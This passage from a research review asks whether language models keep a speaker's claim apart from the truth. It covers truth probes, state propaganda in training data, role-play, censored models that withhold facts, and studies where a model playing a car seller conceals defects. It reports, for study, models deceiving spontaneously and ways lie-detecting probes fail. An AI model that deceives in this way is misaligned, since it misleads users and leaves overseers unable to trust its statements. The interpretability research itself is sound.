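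Ravfogel and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on texts of which 99% were true. Within the first 1,000 batches it had memorized the facts, and it predicted the correct final attribute with near certainty even when the first statement was false. A linear code for truth appeared in its activations only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts. A simple classifier could then use the activations at the second subject to determine whether the first statement was true. At about the same time, the model's predictions after a false statement became less certain. The order makes sense, since a model must store a fact before it can detect that a statement contradicts it.

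The network averages its vectors for the first subject and the first attribute, which roughly cancel only if the attribute is correct. It then rescales the result to a standard length. A true statement leaves a shorter vector, so rescaling magnifies the network's prediction of the second attribute and makes it more confident. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the network, a linear classifier can separate true from false statements at the first attribute after this rescaling but not without it.

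The truth code appeared later when more of the texts were true, but it still appeared when 99.9% were. When all of them were true, it never appeared in networks whose parameters were all trained. These networks learned to ignore the first statement, which didn't help predict the second. However, the code did appear in the simplified network trained only on true texts, where the researchers had fixed the attention weights. So a truth code can also be a by-product of how a network stores facts, and finding one doesn't prove that false text produced it.

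The same sequence occurred with ordinary English sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues used CounterFact, which contains simple statements about facts such as where people were born and what languages they speak. They made false statements by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then paired true statements with true ones and false with false. Small transformers with two to nine layers first memorized the facts, then developed a truth code, and their predictions became less confident after false statements. By the end of training, a linear classifier could separate true from false statements almost perfectly using the last layer. But each model learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that a code learned from birthplaces would also work for languages.

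Llama 3 8B, a model pretrained on ordinary text, behaves similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about the languages people speak, after two true or two false sentences of the same kind. The false sentences cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55, an extra loss of about 2.2 bits. Pushing the activations in one middle layer towards the average for true statements tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences, so the model's predictions depend on whatever that direction encodes. The true and false sentences have the same style, so style can't explain the drop. But the model may have inferred only that this list gives people the wrong languages, which is much narrower than inferring that its author is unreliable.

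In all of these experiments, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows its subject in the artificial texts. If 99% of texts gave Lyon as the capital of France, the network would learn Lyon, and its truth code would mark Paris as false. These experiments therefore can't show whether models track facts or the consensus belief.

The false texts also have no purpose behind them. A seller who lies about a collision chooses her words because of the collision, but a false attribute in these texts is unrelated to the correct one. Once the network has detected a false text, the correct answer no longer helps it predict what comes next, so the best it can do is spread its probability evenly. It therefore learns to recognize an unreliable author, but not to infer what that author is hiding or would like readers to believe.

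It is also unclear whether false statements cluster in real text as they do in the artificial text. As evidence that they do, Ravfogel and colleagues cite the event labels described earlier, which show that events that didn't happen cluster within articles. But the labels don't mark false claims. In *MAVEN-FACT*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) told annotators to judge each event solely from the text, so if a text falsely described an attack, the attack would count as a fact.

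Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) took all 4,480 documents in *MAVEN* from Wikipedia, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. An article about a failed coup or a cancelled tournament naturally mentions several things that didn't happen, which is enough to explain the clustering. False claims probably cluster in real text, since some authors are much less reliable than others, but these labels aren't evidence of that.

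### When every liar tells the same lie

When authors make random errors, their wrong answers differ, so the correct answer can be the most common one even if most authors are wrong, as in the fictional world of simulated authors described earlier. But if most authors repeat the same falsehood, that falsehood is the most common answer.

Suppose that the unreliable authors in the four-token texts all gave the same wrong attribute for each subject. A model that ignored the hidden bit would then divide its probability between two answers, with a loss of H₂(ρ), and a model that used it would have no loss. The saving is again H₂(ρ), so training favors tracking the kind of author as strongly as before. But both kinds of author are now equally consistent, so in an even mixture nothing in the text would show which kind was telling the truth. A classifier could still separate the two groups perfectly,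 but which group it labeled truthful would be arbitrary.

Krestnikov tested whether training itself favors the truth in such a case. In the math experiments mentioned earlier, the text gave no clue to who had written a solution, so a model could not tell groups of authors apart. Each incorrect solution contained either a random error or an error from a single false rule.

The usual way to score such a model is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one incorrect solution. This can be very misleading. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 50% and ten wrong answers 5% each. It has no preference for the truth, but the correct answer beats any single wrong one by ten to one. Krestnikov instead compared the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

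share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

This measure gave the 59% reported earlier for random errors, and its baseline is 50% however many kinds of error there are. Comparing the correct solution only with the error that appeared in the text would have given 77.6%, three times as far above the baseline.

| How the text picks its wrong answers | Model size (parameters) | Share of probability on correct answers |
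|---|---|---|
| At random | 86 million | 59.0% |
| By one false rule | 3.5 to 86 million | 43.5–48.8% |
| At random | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 49.3–50.7% |
| From a list, using a digit of the problem | 418 million to 3.08 billion | 43.1–44.7% |

The false solutions for one false rule were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities, so the smaller models' figures below 50% for that rule don't mean that they preferred the falsehood. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Models smaller than 86 million parameters also showed no preference for the truth over random errors in this collection, although some did in another collection that Krestnikov built. Part of the reason is that very small models waste probability on wrong answers that are absent from their training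 data.

The last row of the table comes from the most informative experiment, in which Krestnikov made each wrong answer by adding a number from a list of ten to the correct result. The last digit of one number in the problem determined which number he added. A model can learn this lookup and then predict the wrong answer from the problem, just as it can predict the right one. The share on correct answers fell below 50% in this case, although Krestnikov scored it against the same set of possible errors as in the random case. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was close to 50%. When it depended on a rule that the models never learned, the share rose to between 53% and 56%, about the same as for random errors.

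The outcome therefore depended on whether the model could predict the falsehood. But the result is weaker than the table suggests. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still got 65% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it only with the wrong answer that the lookup picked. Its share fell below 50% because of the probability on all the other wrong answers. The models may just have become less sure of the arithmetic, and the saved results can't rule that out.

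In an earlier version of the study, Krestnikov argued that a model that compresses its training text should prefer the truth because one correct theory takes less space to store than many unrelated errors. As the main evidence, the correct solution won 47% of comparisons against a single false rule but 79% when the text mixed two false rules. Krestnikov has since found that adding the second rule hardly changed the correct answer's share of the probability, which went from 47.9% to 47.8%. It only split the remaining probability among more wrong answers. Making a false rule longer to describe didn't increase the preference for the truth either. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference grows with the length of the false rule's description, and now treats compression only as the idea that prompted the experiments.

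This weakens the earlier reply that a model with limited space would store the truth because truths are consistent with each other. Small models also failed to favor the truth in Wikipedia text where half the paragraphs consistently replaced France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo. They preferred the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. When a false rule was both consistent and more common than the truth, models favored the false rule. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when it made up 80%.

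The false rules have an advantage over real lies because nothing else in the text depends on whether they are true. Outside these experiments, an engineer who used the wrong arithmetic would build a bridge that fell down, and newspapers would report it. A variant of the task with chained verification made models prefer the truth to a consistent false rule more often, but Krestnikov hasn't measured it with the stricter score. In the other experiments, models also favored correct answers over one false rule, giving them 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. The models are also small by current standards, and nearly all of the evidence comes from arithmetic and algebra.

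### State media in the training text

Propaganda is more like a single false rule than random error. If a government decides to call a war a rescue mission, every newspaper it controls will use the phrase, and a model will learn to predict it whether or not the journalists believe what they write.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured how much of this material reaches training collections, using China as their main case. They started with 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million matching documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about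 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the proportion ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name.

Commercial developers don't publish their training text, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the developers' models. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state-coordinated articles, and asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus to continue each phrase from its first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

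Another way to measure state media is to count pages from state outlets' websites. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million such pages across 114 languages in FineWeb, a large open training collection. They used an existing database to separate independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, which also count as state media, from outlets whose governments control what they publish. The last column of the table multiplies their two figures.

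| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled state media as a share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| English (2025) | 0.19% | 93% | 0.18% |

In English, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures use the 2025 classification, but the 2022 one gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. Much of the recent increase happened because independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web pages, while controlled outlets mostly didn't. State media as a whole remains a tiny part of English text.

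For Chinese, this method finds 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found by matching words. The two figures can be reconciled, because only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. Most of the copies were on other sites, so a filter that blocked state outlets would miss them. Neither figure measures how much of the training text is deceptive, because state outlets also publish true news, including football results.

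To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, each on one of three sets of documents. The first set contained government-scripted articles, the second contained unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and the third was a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then asked each model 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared its answers with those of the original model.

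All three sets made the answers more favorable to the government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 of them, the model gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, it answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" by saying that China is a democratic country, while the model trained on other web text still called China an autocratic state. The comparison with unscripted articles shows that the effect doesn't come only from learning more Chinese or training on more Chinese news. However, adding a concentrated set of articles at the end of training isn't the same as mixing a small amount into trillions of tokens.

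Evidence from commercial models comes from comparing their answers to the same question in different languages. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated each pair of answers into the same language. Nine research assistants chose the answer more favorable to the Chinese government, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China, but only about half the time for questions about other subjects. When a language model judged the answers instead, it chose the one from the Chinese-language prompt more often for GPT-4o (84.0%) than for GPT-3.5 (72.6%).

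The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues tested 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more models' answers in its language favored its government, compared with their answers in English. This comparison can't show by itself that state media is the cause, because speakers of a language may like their government more than foreigners do and write accordingly. The researchers base their conclusion on all the experiments together, and they obtained similar results with the newest models available when they published. This influence through training text is separate from the legal requirement for Chinese companies to restrict their models' answers, which *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* examines.

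The persona hypothesis would predict that a model's answers differ between languages, since language is a feature that a group of authors shares. But these experiments measure how favorably a model describes a government, and a favorable answer can consist entirely of well-chosen truths. They also don't examine the models' activations for facts that the propaganda hides. If a model says in one language that 400 soldiers died and in another that 4,000 did, its answers alone don't show whether it represents either number as the true one, or only as what each group of authors writes.

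Propaganda also works by removing other accounts, which makes the hidden fact harder to learn. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual European model, describes this problem in Russian text. Russian law suppresses writing that contradicts the state on certain subjects, such as gay rights, so most of the surviving Russian text on them expresses a single view. The paper argues that this reflects what the law allows rather than what Russians agree on, so the developers filter Russian web pages by topic. Filtering can reduce the state's influence on the model, but it can't restore what people were afraid to write. The model would have to learn the missing facts from other text, perhaps in another language, before it could recognise that anyone was hiding them.

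## Whether trained models keep a speaker's claim apart from the truth

A model's answers alone can't establish what it represents as true, so researchers have examined models' activations while the models played characters, read about mistaken people, bet against hidden cards or deceived someone.

### Characters with outdated beliefs

Charles Darwin would have said that light travels through a substance called the aether. A model playing Darwin will say the same, although its training data also includes modern physics books that contradict this. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Benjamin Sturgeon and two colleagues, tests whether playing such a character changes only a model's answers or also what its activations represent as true.

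The researchers used ten historical figures, including Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five invented types, such as a radio engineer of the 1930s. For each character, another AI model wrote 120 false statements the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics the character would have recognised as false. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B further (fine-tuned it) on 300 answers in a character's voice, after which it took on the character's identity 98% of the time.

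They trained a truth probe on 1,600 ordinary statements and set its scale so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Role-play raised the score of the character's false beliefs only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.43. True statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. So the model could speak as Darwin with little change in the probe's score for the aether. But the old theories scored well above 0 even before role-play, perhaps because they sound more plausible than the plain errors at the bottom of the scale.

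The model's behaviour is consistent with the small shift. When the researchers had it state one of the character's false beliefs and then objected that many experts disagree, it maintained the claim only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements. It often backed down while still writing in the character's voice.

They compared this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave harmfully in general. After training on bad medical advice, Llama gave harmful answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none. The probe's score rose by 0.28 for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. This model stood by false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them on 82% of related questions, compared with 35% for role-play.

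The shifts of 0.05 and 0.28 aren't directly comparable because they come from different statements. The 0.05 is an average over all the characters' outdated beliefs, while the 0.28 covers only the two topics, out of 13, that moved most. The harmful training left scores on neutral topics almost unchanged. Still, the larger shift shows that training can change the truth probe's scores as well as the model's answers, so a model that keeps a speaker's claim apart from the truth may stop doing so after further training.

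The role-play result partly supports the argument about liars. A model can predict at length what a mistaken person would say while its activations still distinguish most of that person's errors from facts. But Darwin was sincere, so he had no hidden belief for the model to represent. And because modern books agree that the aether doesn't exist, a model that represented only today's consensus would give the same result.

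### Whose truth the probe follows

When the model played a character, the probe's scores fell much less for the false statements that the character would have believed than for those on the other list. Sturgeon and colleagues call this difference the protection gap, and for fine-tuned role-play it was 0.93 in the probe's raw units. The statements on both lists are false today, and the lists differ by design only in what the character would have believed. A positive gap therefore means that the probe responds partly to the character's beliefs and not only to present-day truth.

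How far it follows them depends on the measure. When the researchers retrained the probe on the fine-tuned model and used the 0-to-1 scale, the gap disappeared for ordinary role-play (−0.03) but was 0.20 for a more thorough kind of character training, which starts from a written account of the character's outlook. After that training, the model also stood by the character's errors 62% of the time.

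Most of the gap may also have little to do with the particular character. In another experiment, the researchers put 32 facts about a character's life in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. The gap was 0.88 with the right person's biography, 0.67 with facts mixed from the other characters' lives, and about 0.35 with neutral facts from Wikipedia. Mentioning old-fashioned lives in the prompt seems to be enough to make old-fashioned errors score relatively better. These figures come from a middle layer of Llama and deserve less weight than those from the later layer used for the main results. At the middle layer, the same probe did no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones in a chat format.

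Another probe, trained to tell the two lists of falsehoods apart, was right 95% of the time. Its direction in the activations was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's. This suggests the model represents what a person of the time would believe separately from what is true, although the probe could also be picking up other differences between real superseded theories and invented errors.

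After Burns's label-free work in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues made models answer more truthfully in 2023 by pushing their activations along a truth direction, and Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that truth lies roughly along a single line in large models. In 2025 Stefan Schouten and colleagues found that these directions are sensitive to context, so a probe's output for a sentence can depend on the surrounding text. This could happen because the model tracks what is true for the current speaker or story, or because the probe measures how well a sentence fits the text before it. The finding doesn't show which explanation is right. Training also changes the directions. In the role-play study, the truth direction had a cosine similarity with the original of 0.58 after harmful training and 0.40 after the thorough character training (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated).

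### A slot for the value and a switch for the question

Suppose a text says that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. A capable model will answer "blue" if asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is and "red" if asked what colour it is. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where in its computation the model separates the two answers. They copied a small part of the model's activations on one text into its activations on another and checked whether the answer changed. If a part copied from a text where Anna thinks the cup is red changes the answer from "blue" to "red", that part holds the colour.

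They found that the same part holds the colour for both questions. They located this "value slot" using questions about Anna's belief, and it had 87% to 95% as much control over answers about the real cup. So the slot records a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact.

A second mechanism, which they call a router, acts at the end of the question and selects whether the model gives the real colour or the believed one. They found it by copying activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. The answer changed from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, and never to the colour in the other text. Another, nearly independent router changed the answer from Anna's belief to the real colour. The model also needs these routers in ordinary use. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from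 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut its accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

This is better evidence of separation than a probe gives, because changing the router changes the answer. It also shows that a probe can mislead by finding a distinction the model doesn't use at the point being probed. A simple classifier could identify perfectly, from the activations at the colour word, whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, but the slot that controls the answer treated the two alike.

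However, both colours are in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer anything hidden, and "reality" is whatever the prompt describes. Steele and colleagues also used a harder version, in which Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. But both colours are in this prompt too, so the model only has to choose the one Carol saw. Also, no one in these stories tries to mislead anyone.

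An advertisement for a crashed hatchback is much less helpful, because it would match the example of Anna's cup only if it stated that the car had crashed and that the seller thought otherwise. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model looks up the value in the text when a question requires it, instead of keeping a separate store of each person's beliefs. If so, the mechanism cannot look up a fact the author left out. A router might still select between the seller's inferred belief and the car's inferred condition, but the model would first have to infer both.

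Steele and colleagues review earlier work that read characters' beliefs from models' activations. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues found that representations of reality form in the earliest layers and those of a character's belief in the middle ones. In Steele and colleagues' new experiments, three models with 3 billion parameters either failed to track what Carol saw or relied on which colour came last, while three with 7 billion succeeded. Experiments on very small models could therefore miss an ability that larger ones have.

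### Hidden cards

Poker seems closer to lying, since players bet in ways meant to mislead others about their cards. In the poker study described earlier, Kamel and colleagues trained a model with 87 million parameters on simulated hands. They report that a small neural network could identify the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pair, from the model's activations with about 98% accuracy, compared with about 80% for a linear probe.

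But the game records list each player's cards and the cards on the table, and the rank follows from those cards by the rules of poker. The 98% therefore shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the rank of a hand whose cards the model has already processed. The probe may even do part of this work itself, because a small neural network can learn to recognise a pair from the cards.

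The correlation of 0.59 reported earlier, for a player's chance of winning, is closer to a test of uncertainty because the researchers hid the other players' cards. It accounts for about a third of the variation in that chance. The information was strongest in the first layers and faded in later ones, which would be expected if it mostly summarised the visible cards.

So Kamel and colleagues didn't test whether the model can infer a bluffer's hand. A suitable test would hide the bluffer's cards, show only the betting, and check whether a probe could recover the weak hand behind the large bet.

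*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Three language models played a simple poker game in which each received one card from a deck of 20. Each model saw its own card and everyone's bets, but not its opponents' cards. Linear probes on a model's activations identified an opponent's card more often than guessing at random or always naming the most common card. The models' own stated guesses were generally less accurate than the probes.

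Here the model lacks the fact, and an opponent has a reason to hide it. But a large bet is evidence of a high card, so the probe itself might do part of the inference from a simple record of the bets. In some of the study's other games, a classifier that the researchers trained directly on the information in the prompt stayed near chance, which suggests that the models had done the inference there. The researchers also tested whether the models use what the probes find. Pushing gpt-oss 20B's activations towards a stronger opposing card moved its play in the right direction only about half the time, which is chance.

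The study also used The Chameleon, a party game in which all players except one know a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and the player who doesn't know the word has to bluff. Probes could identify that player better than the baselines did. This suggests that the activations track who is pretending, but the pretender is hiding ignorance, so a model that recognises the bluff has learned something about the player. Similarly, a model could recognise that the car dealer said "accident-free" carelessly without learning anything about the car.

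In neither game does the player's belief differ from the fact. A poker player always knows their own card, so a probe that finds the card also finds what the player believes it to be.

### Models that withhold what they have learned

Propaganda raises the question of whether a model that repeats the official version still retains the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions, kept the 100 that one of the Chinese models answered least accurately, and used 90 of those in the test. For these 90, they collected more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might include. For example, the facts for a question about which symbols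 people use to remember the Tiananmen protests include candles and the image of Tank Man.

Over ten attempts at each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave 26% of the facts correctly. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to these topics, it gave 73%. The extra training couldn't have taught it about Tank Man, so the model must already have stored those facts. Training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, which suggests that the improvement comes partly from weakening the censorship and only partly from encouraging honesty.

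The models could also recognise their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, it judged the answer's accuracy nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, did. Probes trained on pairs like the earlier blue whale example could also detect many false answers about censored topics, although their training included no such answers. But these probes may detect only that an answer resembles those of someone told to say false things, not which historical claim is true.

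This is good evidence that a model can output one claim while storing another, but it doesn't show how the model learned the stored facts. The developers added the censorship by further training, and the models probably learned about Tank Man from text that described him openly. A model that could recover such a fact from censored newspapers alone would support the argument about propaganda much more directly. The study also took its facts from GPT-4.1 mini and had another model check them, so "true" here means what those two models agree on.

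In most experiments on how models represent their own deception, researchers tell the model to lie, but deployed models usually deceive without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario, a true fact and a question about that fact. Some prompts told it to answer dishonestly, while others only gave it a reason to. The table shows how well probes sorted the answers into three groups (chance is about 33%).

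| Deception the probe trained on | Deception in the test | Fabrications identified | Omissions identified | Honest answers identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% | 77% | 95% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 16% | 39% | 99.5% |

Probes trained on instructed lies labelled most spontaneous ones as honest, but the best such probe reached 89% accuracy when it only had to separate deceptive from honest answers. The two kinds of deception are still related. Their directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.01 for unrelated directions, and adding the direction for instructed fabrication raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. The probes may have mislabelled spontaneous lies because they had learned to rely on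 an extra signal that comes from the instruction to lie.

Just before the model began to answer a spontaneous prompt, a probe predicted deception with only 53% accuracy, barely above chance. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) looked more closely at when deception becomes likely in four small models that reason in writing before they answer. In one of their five settings, the model plays a used-car seller with a private list of the car's defects, and a buyer asks questions. Nobody tells the model to lie, and an answer counts as deceptive if it conceals or plays down a listed defect.

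Researchers generated 50 continuations from each of many points in the model's reasoning and counted how many ended in deception. Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of deceptive runs contained a sentence that raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points. On average, this sentence came somewhat past the middle of the reasoning. Classifiers based on words did poorly at spotting such sentences in a setting they hadn't trained on, much as verbal cues to human lies do in new settings. Classifiers based on which earlier words the network was drawing on did better.

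Both studies put the hidden fact in the prompt and have the model do the deceiving. They show that a model can use a fact to avoid stating it. To predict what a human seller writes, a model would instead have to infer a defect from an evasive advertisement that never mentions it.

### How current the evidence is

Probing a model requires access to its activations, so most of this evidence comes from models that anyone can download. Mistral-7B is three years old and Llama 3.3 70B is two. The Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models that Steele and colleagues used date from 2024, and gpt-oss 20B dates from 2025. All of these are about one to three years behind the best current systems, and the poker model of Kamel and colleagues is a small network based on a 2019 design. Models tracked a character's belief only above a certain size, so a failure in an old or small model is weak evidence about current ones.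 A success is more likely to carry over, but the routers and truth directions may work differently in newer models.

Tests of newer models mostly examine their answers. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5, on a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something implies believing it. The models mostly recognised that the sentence was odd, and they accepted it far more often when the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, so that those words didn't express her belief.

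Zheng and colleagues then described situations in which a speaker's belief went against both the facts and her evidence, and asked the models what she could say. The models predicted that she would assert what she believed, which is the right way to predict a mistaken author and is consistent with the objection about belief. But when the same models had to infer a speaker's state of mind from a sentence, their answers didn't match their predictions of what speakers would say. Their written reasoning often cited a known rule about Moore's sentences, so they may have learned the puzzle as a fact about language.

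Training can also stop a model from keeping a claim in the text separate from the truth. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports training that makes a model accept false facts from its prompt. A model treated false claims that were not in the training data as true 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. In a version that marked the facts with a special tag, a measure of the model's internal activity no longer classified the tagged falsehoods as false. A probe on such a model would recover the prompt's claim, even where the original model had rejected it.

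### The missing test

To test the argument about liars, an experiment needs a fact that the text doesn't state, an author who wants to hide it, and some authors who are wrong about it. Each experiment so far lacks at least one of these.

| Experiment | How the model gets the fact | Does the speaker hide it? | Is the speaker ever wrong about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical characters | From training text | No | Yes |
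| Anna's cup | From the prompt | No | Yes |
| Poker with hidden cards | By inference from bets | Yes | No |
| Censored models | From training text | Yes | No |
| Spontaneous deception | From the prompt | Yes | No |
| The missing test | By inference from the text | Yes | Yes |

Nobody appears to have run a test that meets all three conditions. The card game of Sobotka and colleagues comes closest. Showing some players the wrong card would make their beliefs differ from the facts, but the model would also need some evidence of the real card besides the bets.

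A simulated car market would provide such evidence. A program could generate several hundred thousand cars with random histories and write an advertisement for each, based on what its seller believes and wants. The histories need to be random so that a model can't learn them from honest text elsewhere, the way it can learn that camels store fat in their humps. The false sentences must also depend on the hidden history, whereas the toy texts in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* use random attributes.

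Suppose half the cars have crashed and sellers are right about their own cars 90% of the time. Sellers who believe their car is sound write "never crashed". Of those who believe it has crashed, half admit it and half lie by writing "never crashed". Tyres are unevenly worn on 60% of crashed cars and 10% of sound cars. Sincere sellers mention uneven tyres if their car has them, while liars never do.

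| What the advertisement contains so far | Probability that the seller believes the car crashed | Probability that it did crash |
|---|---|---|
| "Never crashed" | 33% | 37% |
| "Never crashed", then a remark about uneven tyres | 0% | 40% |

Before the remark about tyres, the seller's belief and the fact are almost impossible to tell apart. Afterwards the seller must be sincere, yet the car is slightly more likely to have crashed than before. A model that represented only her belief and how often sellers are right would put the chance of a crash at 10%. A probe for the fact and a probe for the belief should give different readings in these cases. Since the researchers wrote the program, they could compare each reading with the correct probability and the car's real history.

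The experiment should use two training collections. One would contain only advertisements, each with at most one clue such as the tyres, so that knowing about the collision would not help predict the text after the clue. The other would follow some advertisements with an inspector's report. A model that put the chance of a crash at 10% when it was 40% would incur an average avoidable loss of 0.45 bits in predicting whether the inspector found one. If only the model trained on the second collection represented the collision, it would have learned to do so from the inspectors' reports, not from the lies alone.

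A probe could learn that tyres go with crashes even if the model does not represent that connection. To prevent this, researchers could train the probe on advertisements that mention an odd-coloured door and test it on ones that mention tyres, since only the collision links the two clues. They should also run the same probe on an untrained network to measure how much the probe can learn by itself. They should train the probe on equal numbers of informed and mistaken sellers, because with the natural mix a probe that read only the seller's belief would be right about the fact 90% of the time.

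The most convincing evidence would come from changing the activations, as Steele and colleagues did. If a model represents the seller's belief and the car's history separately, replacing the activations that represent the history should change its prediction of the inspector's report but not its prediction of the seller's next sentence. Replacing the activations that represent her belief should change its prediction of her next sentence. If the two can't be changed independently, the model has learned to predict the market without representing them separately.

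Simulated sellers also avoid a problem with models that researchers train to lie. *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that such models may not hold the beliefs they nominally lie about, so a lie detector may fail on them because there is no lie to detect. In the car market, the program specifies each seller's belief. When the test moves on to language models as sellers, researchers would have to check the models' beliefs first. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) infers a model's belief about a fact from its answers when it is under no pressure to lie, and checks that related answers agree. It then compares the model's statements with that belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

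The test would be hardest to run on human writing, because researchers seldom know what an author believed. The DeFaBel texts described earlier come with records of their authors' beliefs, some of which are wrong, but the facts are public and the texts contain few signs of whether the author was sincere. Lawsuits might provide better material. Courts sometimes publish internal memos that show what a company thought about its product when it issued a reassuring statement, and later tests may show that the company was wrong. Researchers could then use the same two probes on a model trained on the statements but not on the memos or the tests.

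## What follows for reading a model's knowledge without labels

Researchers could check a probe against a company's internal memos, but most questions have no such record, and for some nobody knows the answer. Researchers developed the label-free methods introduced earlier for such questions. These methods search a model's activations for answers that are consistent with one another, but a model may represent many consistent sets of answers, including false ones.

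### Answers that fit together

The best-known label-free method is contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right. Researchers run a question such as "Are cats mammals?" through a model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations. They rescale the two sets of activations separately, to stop the probe from simply detecting which word came last. The probe then turns each recording into a number between 0 and 1, and training minimises

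loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min[p(yes), p(no)]²

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to the version ending in "Yes" and 0.2 to the version ending in "No". The two numbers should add up to 1, but they miss by 0.1, and squaring that error adds 0.01 to the loss. Squaring the smaller number adds another 0.04. A probe that gave 0.5 to everything would be consistent, but squaring the smaller number would still give it a loss of 0.25.

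Burns and colleagues' probes were about four percentage points more accurate, on average, than the models' own answers, but the comparison slightly favoured the probes. A probe that gets every answer backwards can have the same loss as a perfect one, so the researchers had to decide which end of the scale meant "true". They chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy on the test questions.

The eighteenth-century quack described earlier shows why consistency isn't enough. He sells chalk pills as mercury and wrongly believes that real mercury cures syphilis.

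| Question | Answer in his advertisement | What he believes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the pills mercury? | Yes | No | No |
| Does real mercury cure syphilis? | Yes | Yes | No |

Each column gives every question a definite answer, so a probe that read any column from a model's activations would have a loss of zero. So would a probe that gave the remaining combination, "yes" and then "no", which nobody in the story believes. With 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations that would give a loss of zero.

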